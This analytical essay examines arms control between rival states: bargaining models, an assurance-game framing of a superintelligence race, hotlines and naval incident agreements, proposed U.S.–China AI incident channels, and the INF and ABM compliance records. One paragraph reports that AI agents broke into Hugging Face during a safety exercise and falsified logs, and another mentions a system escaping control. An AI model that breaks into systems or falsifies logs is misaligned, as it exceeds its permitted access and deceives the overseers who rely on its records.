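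Suppose that A in the worked example could also gain 6 by arming, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. Even certain detection would then not be enough. Detecting half of the failed attempts would be enough again only if the saving doubled from 1 to 2. A race between equals is therefore harder to stop than one state's secret program, unless both see the race as much more costly.

Much depends on how bad a conflict looks to the leaders. If A's leaders believed that a conflict would leave them with 11.5 instead of 11, S would fall to 0.5, and no level of detection would support even the one-sided deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders of the major powers do not now see the lack of an agreement as very harmful. He writes that Cold War leaders recognized the danger only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Today's leaders also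 fear that if they look eager for arms control, the other side will demand concessions elsewhere.

Even when a deal is possible, it may never happen. In Coe and Vaynman's model, having no deal is always stable too, because neither side gains by offering restraint if it expects none in return. For a deal to happen, someone has to propose terms and both sides have to believe the terms will be kept.

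### The race to superintelligence as an assurance game

Writers on superintelligence have made a more optimistic version of the argument, which uses an assurance game. Neither side in such a game wants to cheat, so monitoring only has to reassure each side about the other, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model B wants to cheat and monitoring has to deter it.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant two assumptions to people who think the United States must race: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make the race ruinous. A system powerful enough to defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. If a nuclear-armed rival saw the system coming, it might attack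 the data centers before the system was finished. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. According to their text, a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, though their printed table reverses these two payoffs. With the numbers in the text, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 33 percent. Even poor monitoring could therefore be enough, as long as both governments saw mutual restraint as by far the best outcome.

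In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that puts survival first will build. If monitoring reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the same government would hold back, even if its attitude toward China had not changed.

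Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because armies and civilians will use nearly the same systems everywhere. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because a project to build it would probably need huge data centers that satellites could see.

### Whether governments know which game they are in

The argument's weak point is its assumption that governments understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman say they assume this without arguing for it. The assumption is fair in a reply to advocates of racing, whose case also depends on informed and rational governments, but it does not establish that real governments see the race as an assurance game. A government that thought superintelligence would be decisive, but did not expect its own system to harm it, would want to win, and reassurance that its rival was holding back would make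 winning look easier.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models such a government. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ (psi), the strength of the rivalry. Slowing down to make AI safer reduces a country's security if its rival keeps going, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. The paper treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger while the harm from unsafe AI lies in the future.

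This conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines security. The formula has no term for a disaster that would ruin both countries, and that disaster is the only reason Katzke and Futerman see an assurance game. Under the formula alone, two equally capable countries would gain from pausing together only if ψ were greater than 1, that is, if each cared more about its rival's capability than about its own. If ψ were less than 1, both would prefer to race, and the game would be deadlock.

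Roussel and colleagues, whose model depends on how much harm governments expect from losing control, think the room for a moratorium on superintelligence looks limited now but is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in later polls 64 percent of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until they can show it is safe. But these signs of support come mostly from researchers and the American public, so they are weak evidence of what officials in Washington believe, and even weaker evidence of what officials in Beijing believe.

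Progress in AI could also push governments toward a race. In the same model, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side is sure that it could win. That doubt shrinks as the technology gets closer. If fear of losing control doesn't grow quickly enough to offset this, a race becomes more likely as it becomes more dangerous.

A government that can't tell whether its rival would be tempted to cheat on a joint pause has good reason to prepare for the possibility that it would. Gan assumes that each country would be tempted. An agreement is then possible only if the monitoring needed to remove the temptation costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of monitoring, which they consider trivial beside the cost of arms. In Gan's example, it is large enough that doubling it rules out an agreement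 from the start.

Gan's results also support the lesson about fast technologies. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real gap between the United States and China. The important result is that the closer the rivals are, the better the monitoring has to be.

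Monitoring can also help by limiting what a cheater gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that would build checks into AI chips, addresses the risk that a country could suddenly break an agreement and restart the race with an advantage. The agreement's stability then depends on how much a country improves its chance of winning by breaking it first. According to the study, verification should keep that improvement small by making a large secret lead hard to build, unless someone defeats the verification itself. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, good monitoring would then lower W as well as raise τ.

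### The determined cheater

Coe and Vaynman's model can represent most of the governments that critics say will cheat whatever the incentives, without assuming that they are irrational. A determined cheater may expect enormous gains from being armed, which makes W large, and the table above shows how much more detection that requires. Or it may not mind a war very much, which makes V large. In the worked example, if a war would leave B with 9 instead of 8, A and B would save nothing by avoiding it, and no agreement would be possible. In these cases, A can calculate that it should refuse the deal or demand better monitoring. A's leaders don't have to like B or think it honest, but they do have to estimate what B wants.

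Signing with a determined cheater may also do less harm than it seems. Coe and Vaynman point out that if monitoring were perfect, cheating on the deal would turn out the same as having no deal. B would arm, A would know immediately, and A would respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. This argument is good when only B has given something up, but weaker when A has stopped its own program, since A then has to restart it. It also assumes that A acts on what it knows, and Trachtenberg and Dodge argue that democracies delay doing so.

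Leaders who misjudge the odds are a bigger problem for the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know every number in it, and that A is unsure only about whether B is secretly arming. Suppose A would detect 60 percent of failed attempts to arm, but B's leader believes the figure is 30 percent. In the first worked example, where 50 percent is enough to deter cheating, he will cheat, and both countries will probably end up in the conflict that the deal could have prevented. To deter him, A has to convince him that it can see what he is doing. Governments are reluctant to do that, because the evidence can also teach a rival how to hide better.

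In the model, A also never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would, because a state that might lose its reward while complying has less reason to comply. An agreement on AI could easily have this problem, since a large training run for a commercial product may look much like a forbidden one.

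Two careful advisers to A's government could agree that its intelligence agencies would detect 70 percent of failed attempts and still disagree about whether to sign. Suppose one puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 10 percent per period, and the other at 15 percent. The first should recommend signing, because 50 percent detection is enough, and the second should refuse, because the deal needs 82 percent. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study from a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of the frustration over verification to disputes of this kind. It treats "adequacy" and "trust" as political judgments that better technology cannot settle.

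Nuclear engineers could estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody has comparable experience with secretly building a decisive AI system. Experts still disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that verification can make coordination possible between countries that deeply distrust each other, but it assumes a future in which the great powers already have the political will to coordinate. Two governments with equally good satellites could disagree about whether the same agreement was safe to sign unless they shared some estimate of how quickly a secret project could succeed.

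## The view that looser measures can work where treaties between rivals cannot

Governments that disagree about how fast a rival could cheat on an AI treaty can still agree to warn each other before a missile test. Erica Lonergan, who studies international security, argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that the United States and China should begin with confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and advance notices, that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. She sees little appetite among the great powers for new arms control treaties, and she expects uncertainty about AI's military value to make them reluctant to accept limits on it. Other writers would leave the great powers out for now and have willing states ban a weapon among themselves, in the hope that the ban will eventually make the weapon shameful for everyone.

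Lonergan doesn't call confidence-building measures arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and don't change the balance of power. Kennedy (1963) used the term "arms control" as broadly as Schelling and Halperin did when he described the new hotline to Moscow as "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

### The hotline, the rules at sea and the message centers

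During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington received a tougher demand from Moscow while still drafting its reply to the previous message. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The United States wanted to save the link for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to *Hotline*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet leaders used it much more freely during the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbors, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). In October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

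The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet sailors and pilots. Crews had been bumping each other's ships, shining lights at the bridges to blind the people steering, and making threatening passes. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the carrier USS Essex off Norway. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, write that this came perilously close to starting a conflict. The agreement's terms, listed by FAS, prohibited simulated attacks and shining lights at bridges, required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, and called for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to discuss them.

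That annual meeting was the only means of enforcement. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Officials in Washington considered postponing that year's review. According to the naval historian David Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), a legal adviser persuaded them that the review was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow as planned. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

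The agreement faced a harder test that September, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) reports that the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment ended. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. If so, the agreement survived partly because of a rivalry inside the Soviet armed forces.

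The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created in 1987, handle more routine traffic. One is in the State Department and the other in the Russian (then Soviet) defense ministry. Staff at the American center watch the line around the clock, translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies concerned, and the two sides test the connection every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Most messages are notices that other agreements require. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile and to say where it will take off and land.

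The centers can also carry unscheduled messages. On September 11, 2001, when American forces went on high alert, the State Department used its center to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a near-disaster in 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the officers watching the early warning system. Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

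### Why a hostile state would use them

None of these measures requires either side to believe the other means well. A government that tests a missile gains from announcing the test truthfully, even to a rival it dislikes, because the rival might otherwise mistake it for an attack and fire back. The rival can also check the notice, since its own radars will show whether the missile is heading for the declared area. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat is so small that very little monitoring is enough.

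Trust can still grow out of such contacts. When the Soviet delegation arrived in Washington for the first naval review in 1973, its luggage went missing. The head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Weinel, falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. Schelling had thought that admitting distrust might help, and it seems to have helped here.

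The best evidence that launch notices can survive hostility comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia suspended the New START treaty in February 2023, but Alberque and colleagues find that Russia and the United States have kept sending launch notices under their 1988 agreement. Much of the record is confidential, so they rely on official statements and on neither side having accused the other of stopping. Russia even notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024.

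More ambitious arrangements did worse. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where their officers would share early warning data. Disputes over missile defense, funding and liability stalled it, and the two governments eventually abandoned it. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail.

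### Proposals for AI

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) explained why military AI might need similar measures. A human commander can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas the AI systems of the time could not interpret such broad guidance. Today's models interpret it much better, but when a drone swerves toward a foreign ship, the captain still can't tell whether a person, a program or a fault made it turn.

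Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. It would copy the 1972 naval agreement and give armed forces a forum for sharing information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. He also counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy as a confidence-building measure. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, which sets out shared principles.

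Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made the most detailed recent proposals for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). It was published shortly before the September summit at which the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, and that Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized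 or still under investigation.

Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. For example, an officer who approves whatever the software recommends satisfies some definitions of human control and fails others. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) describe an American missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. According to an investigation they cite, an AI targeting platform had relied on old data that classified the site as a military compound, and the people involved deferred to the platform.

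Rival states could already have used a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If such agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, both Washington and Beijing would want Washington to explain quickly what had happened.

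But good faith matters more for an AI incident than for a missile test, for two reasons. Nobody can give a day's notice of an accident, so the explanation has to come afterwards, while the victim is deciding how to respond. And radar can't confirm that an AI agent acted without orders, so a government could launch a deliberate cyberattack and then use the hotline to call it a malfunction. The victim could partly test that claim by asking for technical details that help it expel the intruder, and by watching whether the attack stops. Providing those details would make the government's story more believable, but might also reveal how its systems work. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

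### When a rival doesn't want to talk

A hotline helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. The Straits Times also reports the view of Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang himself warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A hotline would be useless in that case if no one had the authority to answer it.

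India, like China, has left a hotline unused. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistani airspace before crashing. The two countries have had a military hotline since 1971, but Alberque and colleagues write that India did not use it and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

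Critics of agreements with China also point to its conduct at sea. The Daily Signal's *What's the takeaway from President Obama's meetings with Chinese president Xi-Jinping?* lists the incidents that followed the 1998 U.S.-China maritime consultation agreement, starting with the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises the case for going further and rejecting a new naval agreement, partly because of China's "broken promises" to its neighbors. However, the 1998 agreement was weaker than the U.S.-Soviet agreement it was modelled on. It kept the annual meetings but, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, left out the special signals that let American and Soviet ships tell each other what they were doing.

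Geography may matter more than the promises each side makes. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world, so its crews needed the rules as much as American crews did. Most Chinese encounters with American ships and aircraft happen close to China, where Beijing would prefer the Americans not to be. A government that wants its rival to leave may find some danger useful. Even the Soviet agreement offered little protection against this. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that Russia and the United States reaffirmed it in June 2016, after the Americans had complained of several aggressive Russian encounters over the previous year.

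Other measures are harder to sustain in war. The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, commits European and North American states to exchange information about their armed forces. In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop doing so, which Lonergan cites as proof of how easily a state can abandon a voluntary measure. Russia kept sending launch notices, which protect it from an American mistake, whereas data on its army would help Ukraine and the countries arming it. Rivals are therefore likely to keep an AI incident line open through a crisis but stop sharing information about deployed AI systems as soon as it becomes valuable to an enemy.

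### Treaties without the great powers

Supporters of treaties among willing states have a different complaint, which is that the CCW decides by consensus and the states most actively developing autonomous weapons are among those that block decisions. Wan and colleagues propose bypassing those states. They wrote their article for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, after a two-day research event in April 2026 where participants used the center's data on past agreements.

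Wan and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the same article, they say verification came about because adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to learn about it. The second explanation depends on fear rather than trust, and it fits the Soviet–American treaties better.

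They think the chance for verified treaties between great powers has passed for now, so they turn to the Oslo Process of 2007, which sought to ban cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. The participating states committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included campaign groups. The resulting ban has 111 members. In 1997, 122 states had signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

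A treaty of this kind is meant to use stigma to influence states that haven't joined it. If most governments treat a weapon as disgraceful, an army that uses it damages its reputation, loses allies' support and has trouble finding suppliers. There is some evidence for this. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but in 2014, and again in 2022, it adopted a policy against using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In November 2024, however, it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

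Cluster munitions are a harder case for the theory. Russia and Ukraine have both openly used them, although Wan and colleagues maintain that the treaty banning them has imposed real reputational costs on users. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, allies that had joined the ban, including Britain and Canada, publicly distanced themselves from the decision. Their criticism shows that the stigma exists, but the United States sent the shells anyway because Ukraine was short of ammunition and neither country had given up the right to use them.

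The landmine treaty then began to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. All five border Russia, which never joined. When President Alexander Stubb announced Finland's withdrawal, he cited the country's long border with Russia and the way Russia fights, according to RBC's Russian-language overview, *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026). Finland now plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, sees a conflict between this reversal and Finland's campaign for international controls on AI.

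Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, a step that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected that rules meant for war are undermined if states keep them in peacetime and drop them when they feel threatened. His criticism identifies the weakness of a treaty that binds only willing states, which is that the burden is heaviest for members that border a non-member, and that neighbor accepts no limits in return.

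Finland and the other states that withdrew gave the required six months' notice and left openly, so their withdrawals don't show that members can't be trusted. More than 150 states remain in the treaty, and for most of them giving up mines is a small sacrifice. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably attract a similar membership, and the first to leave would probably be the same states on Russia's border, which are watching drones dominate the war in Ukraine. Violations would also be harder to stigmatize. A landmine or an unexploded bomblet is recognizable as a banned weapon, but the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like the wreckage of a piloted one. Wan and colleagues want a treaty before armies come to depend on autonomy, and the CCW's plan to spend two more years on an instrument makes that less likely.

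### Restraint without any text

Rivals sometimes limit their weapons without signing an agreement. CNAS cites anti-satellite weapons as an apparent Cold War example. In 1983, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing them as long as others did the same. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 1985, and Congress then barred further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Neither country destroyed another satellite until 2008, when the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites, a year after a Chinese anti-satellite test.

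Each side could see the other's tests and knew, as in the nuclear test pause that Schelling described, that its own test would free the other to resume. Tacit restraint needs no negotiation or ratification, so it appeals to governments that can't risk being seen dealing with an enemy. But a rival must be able to observe the restraint. An army that decided to keep a person in control of its drones would have trouble convincing a rival of this, because the drones would look the same either way.

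### Whether cheap measures restrain anything

Sceptics reply that states accept these measures because they give up nothing by doing so, and that such measures restrain nothing. This is a fair criticism of the Political Declaration, since sixty governments can endorse general principles without changing a single weapon. It is less fair about notices. China has resisted a formal launch-notice agreement with the United States because, according to Alberque and colleagues, it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering, so it evidently thinks that a notice gives something away. Under the naval agreement, both fleets also gave up tactics that they had been using on purpose.

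Supporters also answer that reducing accidents is worthwhile even if the arsenals stay the same. Suppose that encounters between two rival forces carry a 1 in 500 chance each year of starting a war that neither side wants. Over twenty years, the chance of such a war is nearly 4 percent. A measure that halves the yearly risk lowers the twenty-year risk to about 2 percent. Even a government that plans to win the rivalry should want that reduction, because it would gain nothing from the war.

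It is hard to show that the measures have this effect. Winkler reports that incidents at sea fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years, and Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But tension was also easing in the first years of the agreement. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who argue that the message centers have reduced the danger, concede that little public evidence connects the centers to the absence of accidental escalation. They add that the centers were never designed for a government that deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war, as they believe Russia has done over Ukraine.

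Lonergan also warns that negotiating the measures can become an end in itself. An AI incident channel would not be worth having if it let two governments claim progress while they automated their forces as fast as they could. It might even encourage them to take greater risks if leaders came to believe that a phone call could undo a machine's mistake. The channel could still stop a single escaped agent or misread drone from starting a war. But it would not slow the race for better weapons, and a government that expects to lose that race would have the same reasons to fear its rival as before.

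## Whether hostile states have kept arms agreements

Hostile states have kept some arms agreements and broken others, which suggests that arms control doesn't depend on good faith in the everyday sense. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of missiles under each other's inspection. But the Soviet Union also ran a huge biological weapons program for about twenty years after signing a treaty banning such weapons. Since the same government did both, its character alone can't explain why it kept one agreement and broke the other.

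### Why rivals sign at all

Vaynman's study of when enemies sign arms agreements is the broadest. She counted roughly 225 written agreements, including hotlines and demilitarized zones as well as missile treaties. She also recorded how the parties to each agreement would know whether the others were complying. Some agreements have no provision for this, some rely on each state's reports about its own forces, and some allow on-site inspections.

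A list of signed agreements can't show why states sign, because it leaves out the states that refused. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which covers agreements from 1816 to 2007, therefore compares pairs of states that reached an agreement with pairs that didn't. After allowing for other influences, she found that political upheaval in one of the two countries made an agreement more likely, whether she measured upheaval by changes of leader or cabinet or by strikes, riots and demonstrations.

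Her explanation is that upheaval makes foreign governments less sure of their earlier judgments. Suppose a rival may be either strongly or weakly tempted to cheat. An observer is most uncertain when it gives each possibility a 50 percent chance. If it puts the chance of strong temptation at 10 or 90 percent, it is confident, whether or not it is right. A new leader or a wave of riots can push a confident observer toward 50 percent, even if nobody can tell whether the change is for the better.

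States that expect restraint from each other often have no formal agreement, because they don't think they need one. When they become less sure of that restraint, they write the rules down and add light reporting, which Vaynman calls "hedging". In February 1999, for example, after changes of government in both countries, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The agreement didn't stop them from fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir, a few months later.

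States that expected their rivals to cheat had no arms agreements with them because they thought such agreements would be dangerous. When states become less sure that a rival will cheat, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with close monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

In this invented example, an agreement the rival keeps is worth 10 to a government, compared with having no agreement. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20, or 4 if inspectors catch the cheating early. Inspections always subtract 2 because they take money and expose secrets. The table shows the average result of signing.

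| Chance that the rival will cheat | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 6.6 |
| 50 percent | −5 | 1 |
| 90 percent | −17 | −4.6 |

If the other state has a 10 percent chance of cheating, inspections aren't worth their cost. At 50 percent, an agreement is worth signing only if it includes inspections. At 90 percent, even an agreement with inspections isn't worth signing, because the government pays for inspections every time but almost never benefits from a kept agreement.

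A government that is nearly certain its rival will cheat therefore still won't sign a deal, and Vaynman agrees with the sceptics about this. She disagrees with them about how much that belief has to change. In the example, the government signs while it still thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, so it doesn't need to trust its rival. Such beliefs mattered less in the model she built with Coe, because good enough monitoring could deter any cheater. They matter more when monitoring is imperfect and expensive.

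Other scholars, such as Nelson (2013) in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, treat uncertainty as an obstacle to agreement. Vaynman's narrower claim concerns only uncertainty that replaces a firm belief, so a government that began with an open mind would have no reason to become keener on a deal.

Her statistics cover the signing of agreements and don't show whether states kept them. They also fit another explanation. Unrest may push a government to spend less on its army and more on its people, in which case it really does want limits and its rival correctly recognizes this. The two explanations are hard to separate in the case she studies most closely.

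### The INF Treaty

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side had doubts about the other during the negotiations. Vaynman writes that in late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in that year's elections, and concluded that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home. She infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether these pressures had made the United States more serious about limits. She thinks the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

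Others would credit Gorbachev, who was changing Soviet policy. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that Soviet leaders came to see less need for secrecy in the mid-1980s, which made inspections acceptable. But American officials couldn't be sure of this change when they negotiated, so they asked for safeguards in case it wasn't real.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other extensively under the INF Treaty. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), by May 1991 American inspectors had watched the Soviet Union eliminate 1,846 missiles, and Soviet inspectors had watched the United States eliminate 846. The Soviet Union met the treaty's deadline even though it had to give up more than twice as many missiles. Up to 30 inspectors from each country lived outside a missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk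 in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles that left. By June 1994, apart from this continuous monitoring, the Americans had made 459 inspections at formerly Soviet sites, and Soviet or Russian teams had made 275 at American ones.

The INF Treaty let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10, until June 2001, before the Russian violation began. The dates below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The date of the first complaint comes from the Arms Control Association, a group in Washington.

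| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret work on the 9M729 cruise missile |
| 2008 | American officials notice suspicious activity |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| May 2013 | The United States first raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly declares a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia evidently starts deploying the missile |
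| February 2, 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
| August 2, 2019 | The treaty ends |

Eleven years passed between the first suspicion of a violation and the end of the INF Treaty, and Russia deployed the 9M729 missile more than two years before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Russia's testing method caused part of the delay. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used an exception that let a country test long-range missiles from fixed launchers if it meant to base them on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either test might have looked legal alone, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden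 range.

When the United States complained, Russian officials denied everything and asked for more details. Coats said they wanted to learn how the Americans had found out. The Russians admitted the missile existed only after Washington published its name in late 2017, and then said its range was legal. When the United States declared the violation, FAS suggested two reasons the finding had taken six years. American analysts may have disagreed about the missile, or Russia may not have fired it beyond 500 kilometers until 2012 or 2013.

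American choices explain the rest of the delay. The Obama administration wanted to bring Russia back into compliance, and in early 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". Gray's followers can fairly argue that this is how democracies persuade themselves not to respond. They can also cite Coats, who thought Russia wanted to keep the United States bound while building its own missiles.

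The 1987 INF Treaty had at least a decade of apparent compliance, and all 2,692 missiles were eliminated, but Russia's reasons for keeping it weakened. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that India, Iran and other countries had missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. Since the United States was the only other power the treaty restrained in practice, an American promise mattered less to Moscow than it had in 1987.

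The timing of Russia's violation of the INF Treaty doesn't prove that Russia cheated because inspections had ended. The short-notice inspections had covered formerly declared sites, and the permanent inspectors had watched a plant at Votkinsk, but a different organization, Novator, designed the 9M729, the missile that broke the treaty. American intelligence agencies also detected the violation after the inspections had ended. The treaty failed mainly afterward, when the United States could not persuade Russia to stop.

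### Missile limits checked by satellite

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that allowed no on-site inspections. The agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years, with about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites, later one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", mostly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these were closed deals.

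The two sides broadly kept the launcher limits. The Soviet Union then filled its silos with new missiles that could carry several warheads each, up to ten on the largest. Trachtenberg holds this build-up against the ABM Treaty, but the treaty put no cap on offensive missiles, and the launcher freeze didn't limit warheads. Soviet leaders mostly built what the agreements allowed, and the United States had fielded its own multiple-warhead missiles first, in 1970. The treaty did disappoint the Americans who had hoped it would slow the build-up.

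The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building an early-warning radar deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defense. American satellites found the radar in 1983. Egel and Vaynman write that the Soviet Union also violated SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified, by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting test data it was supposed to leave readable.

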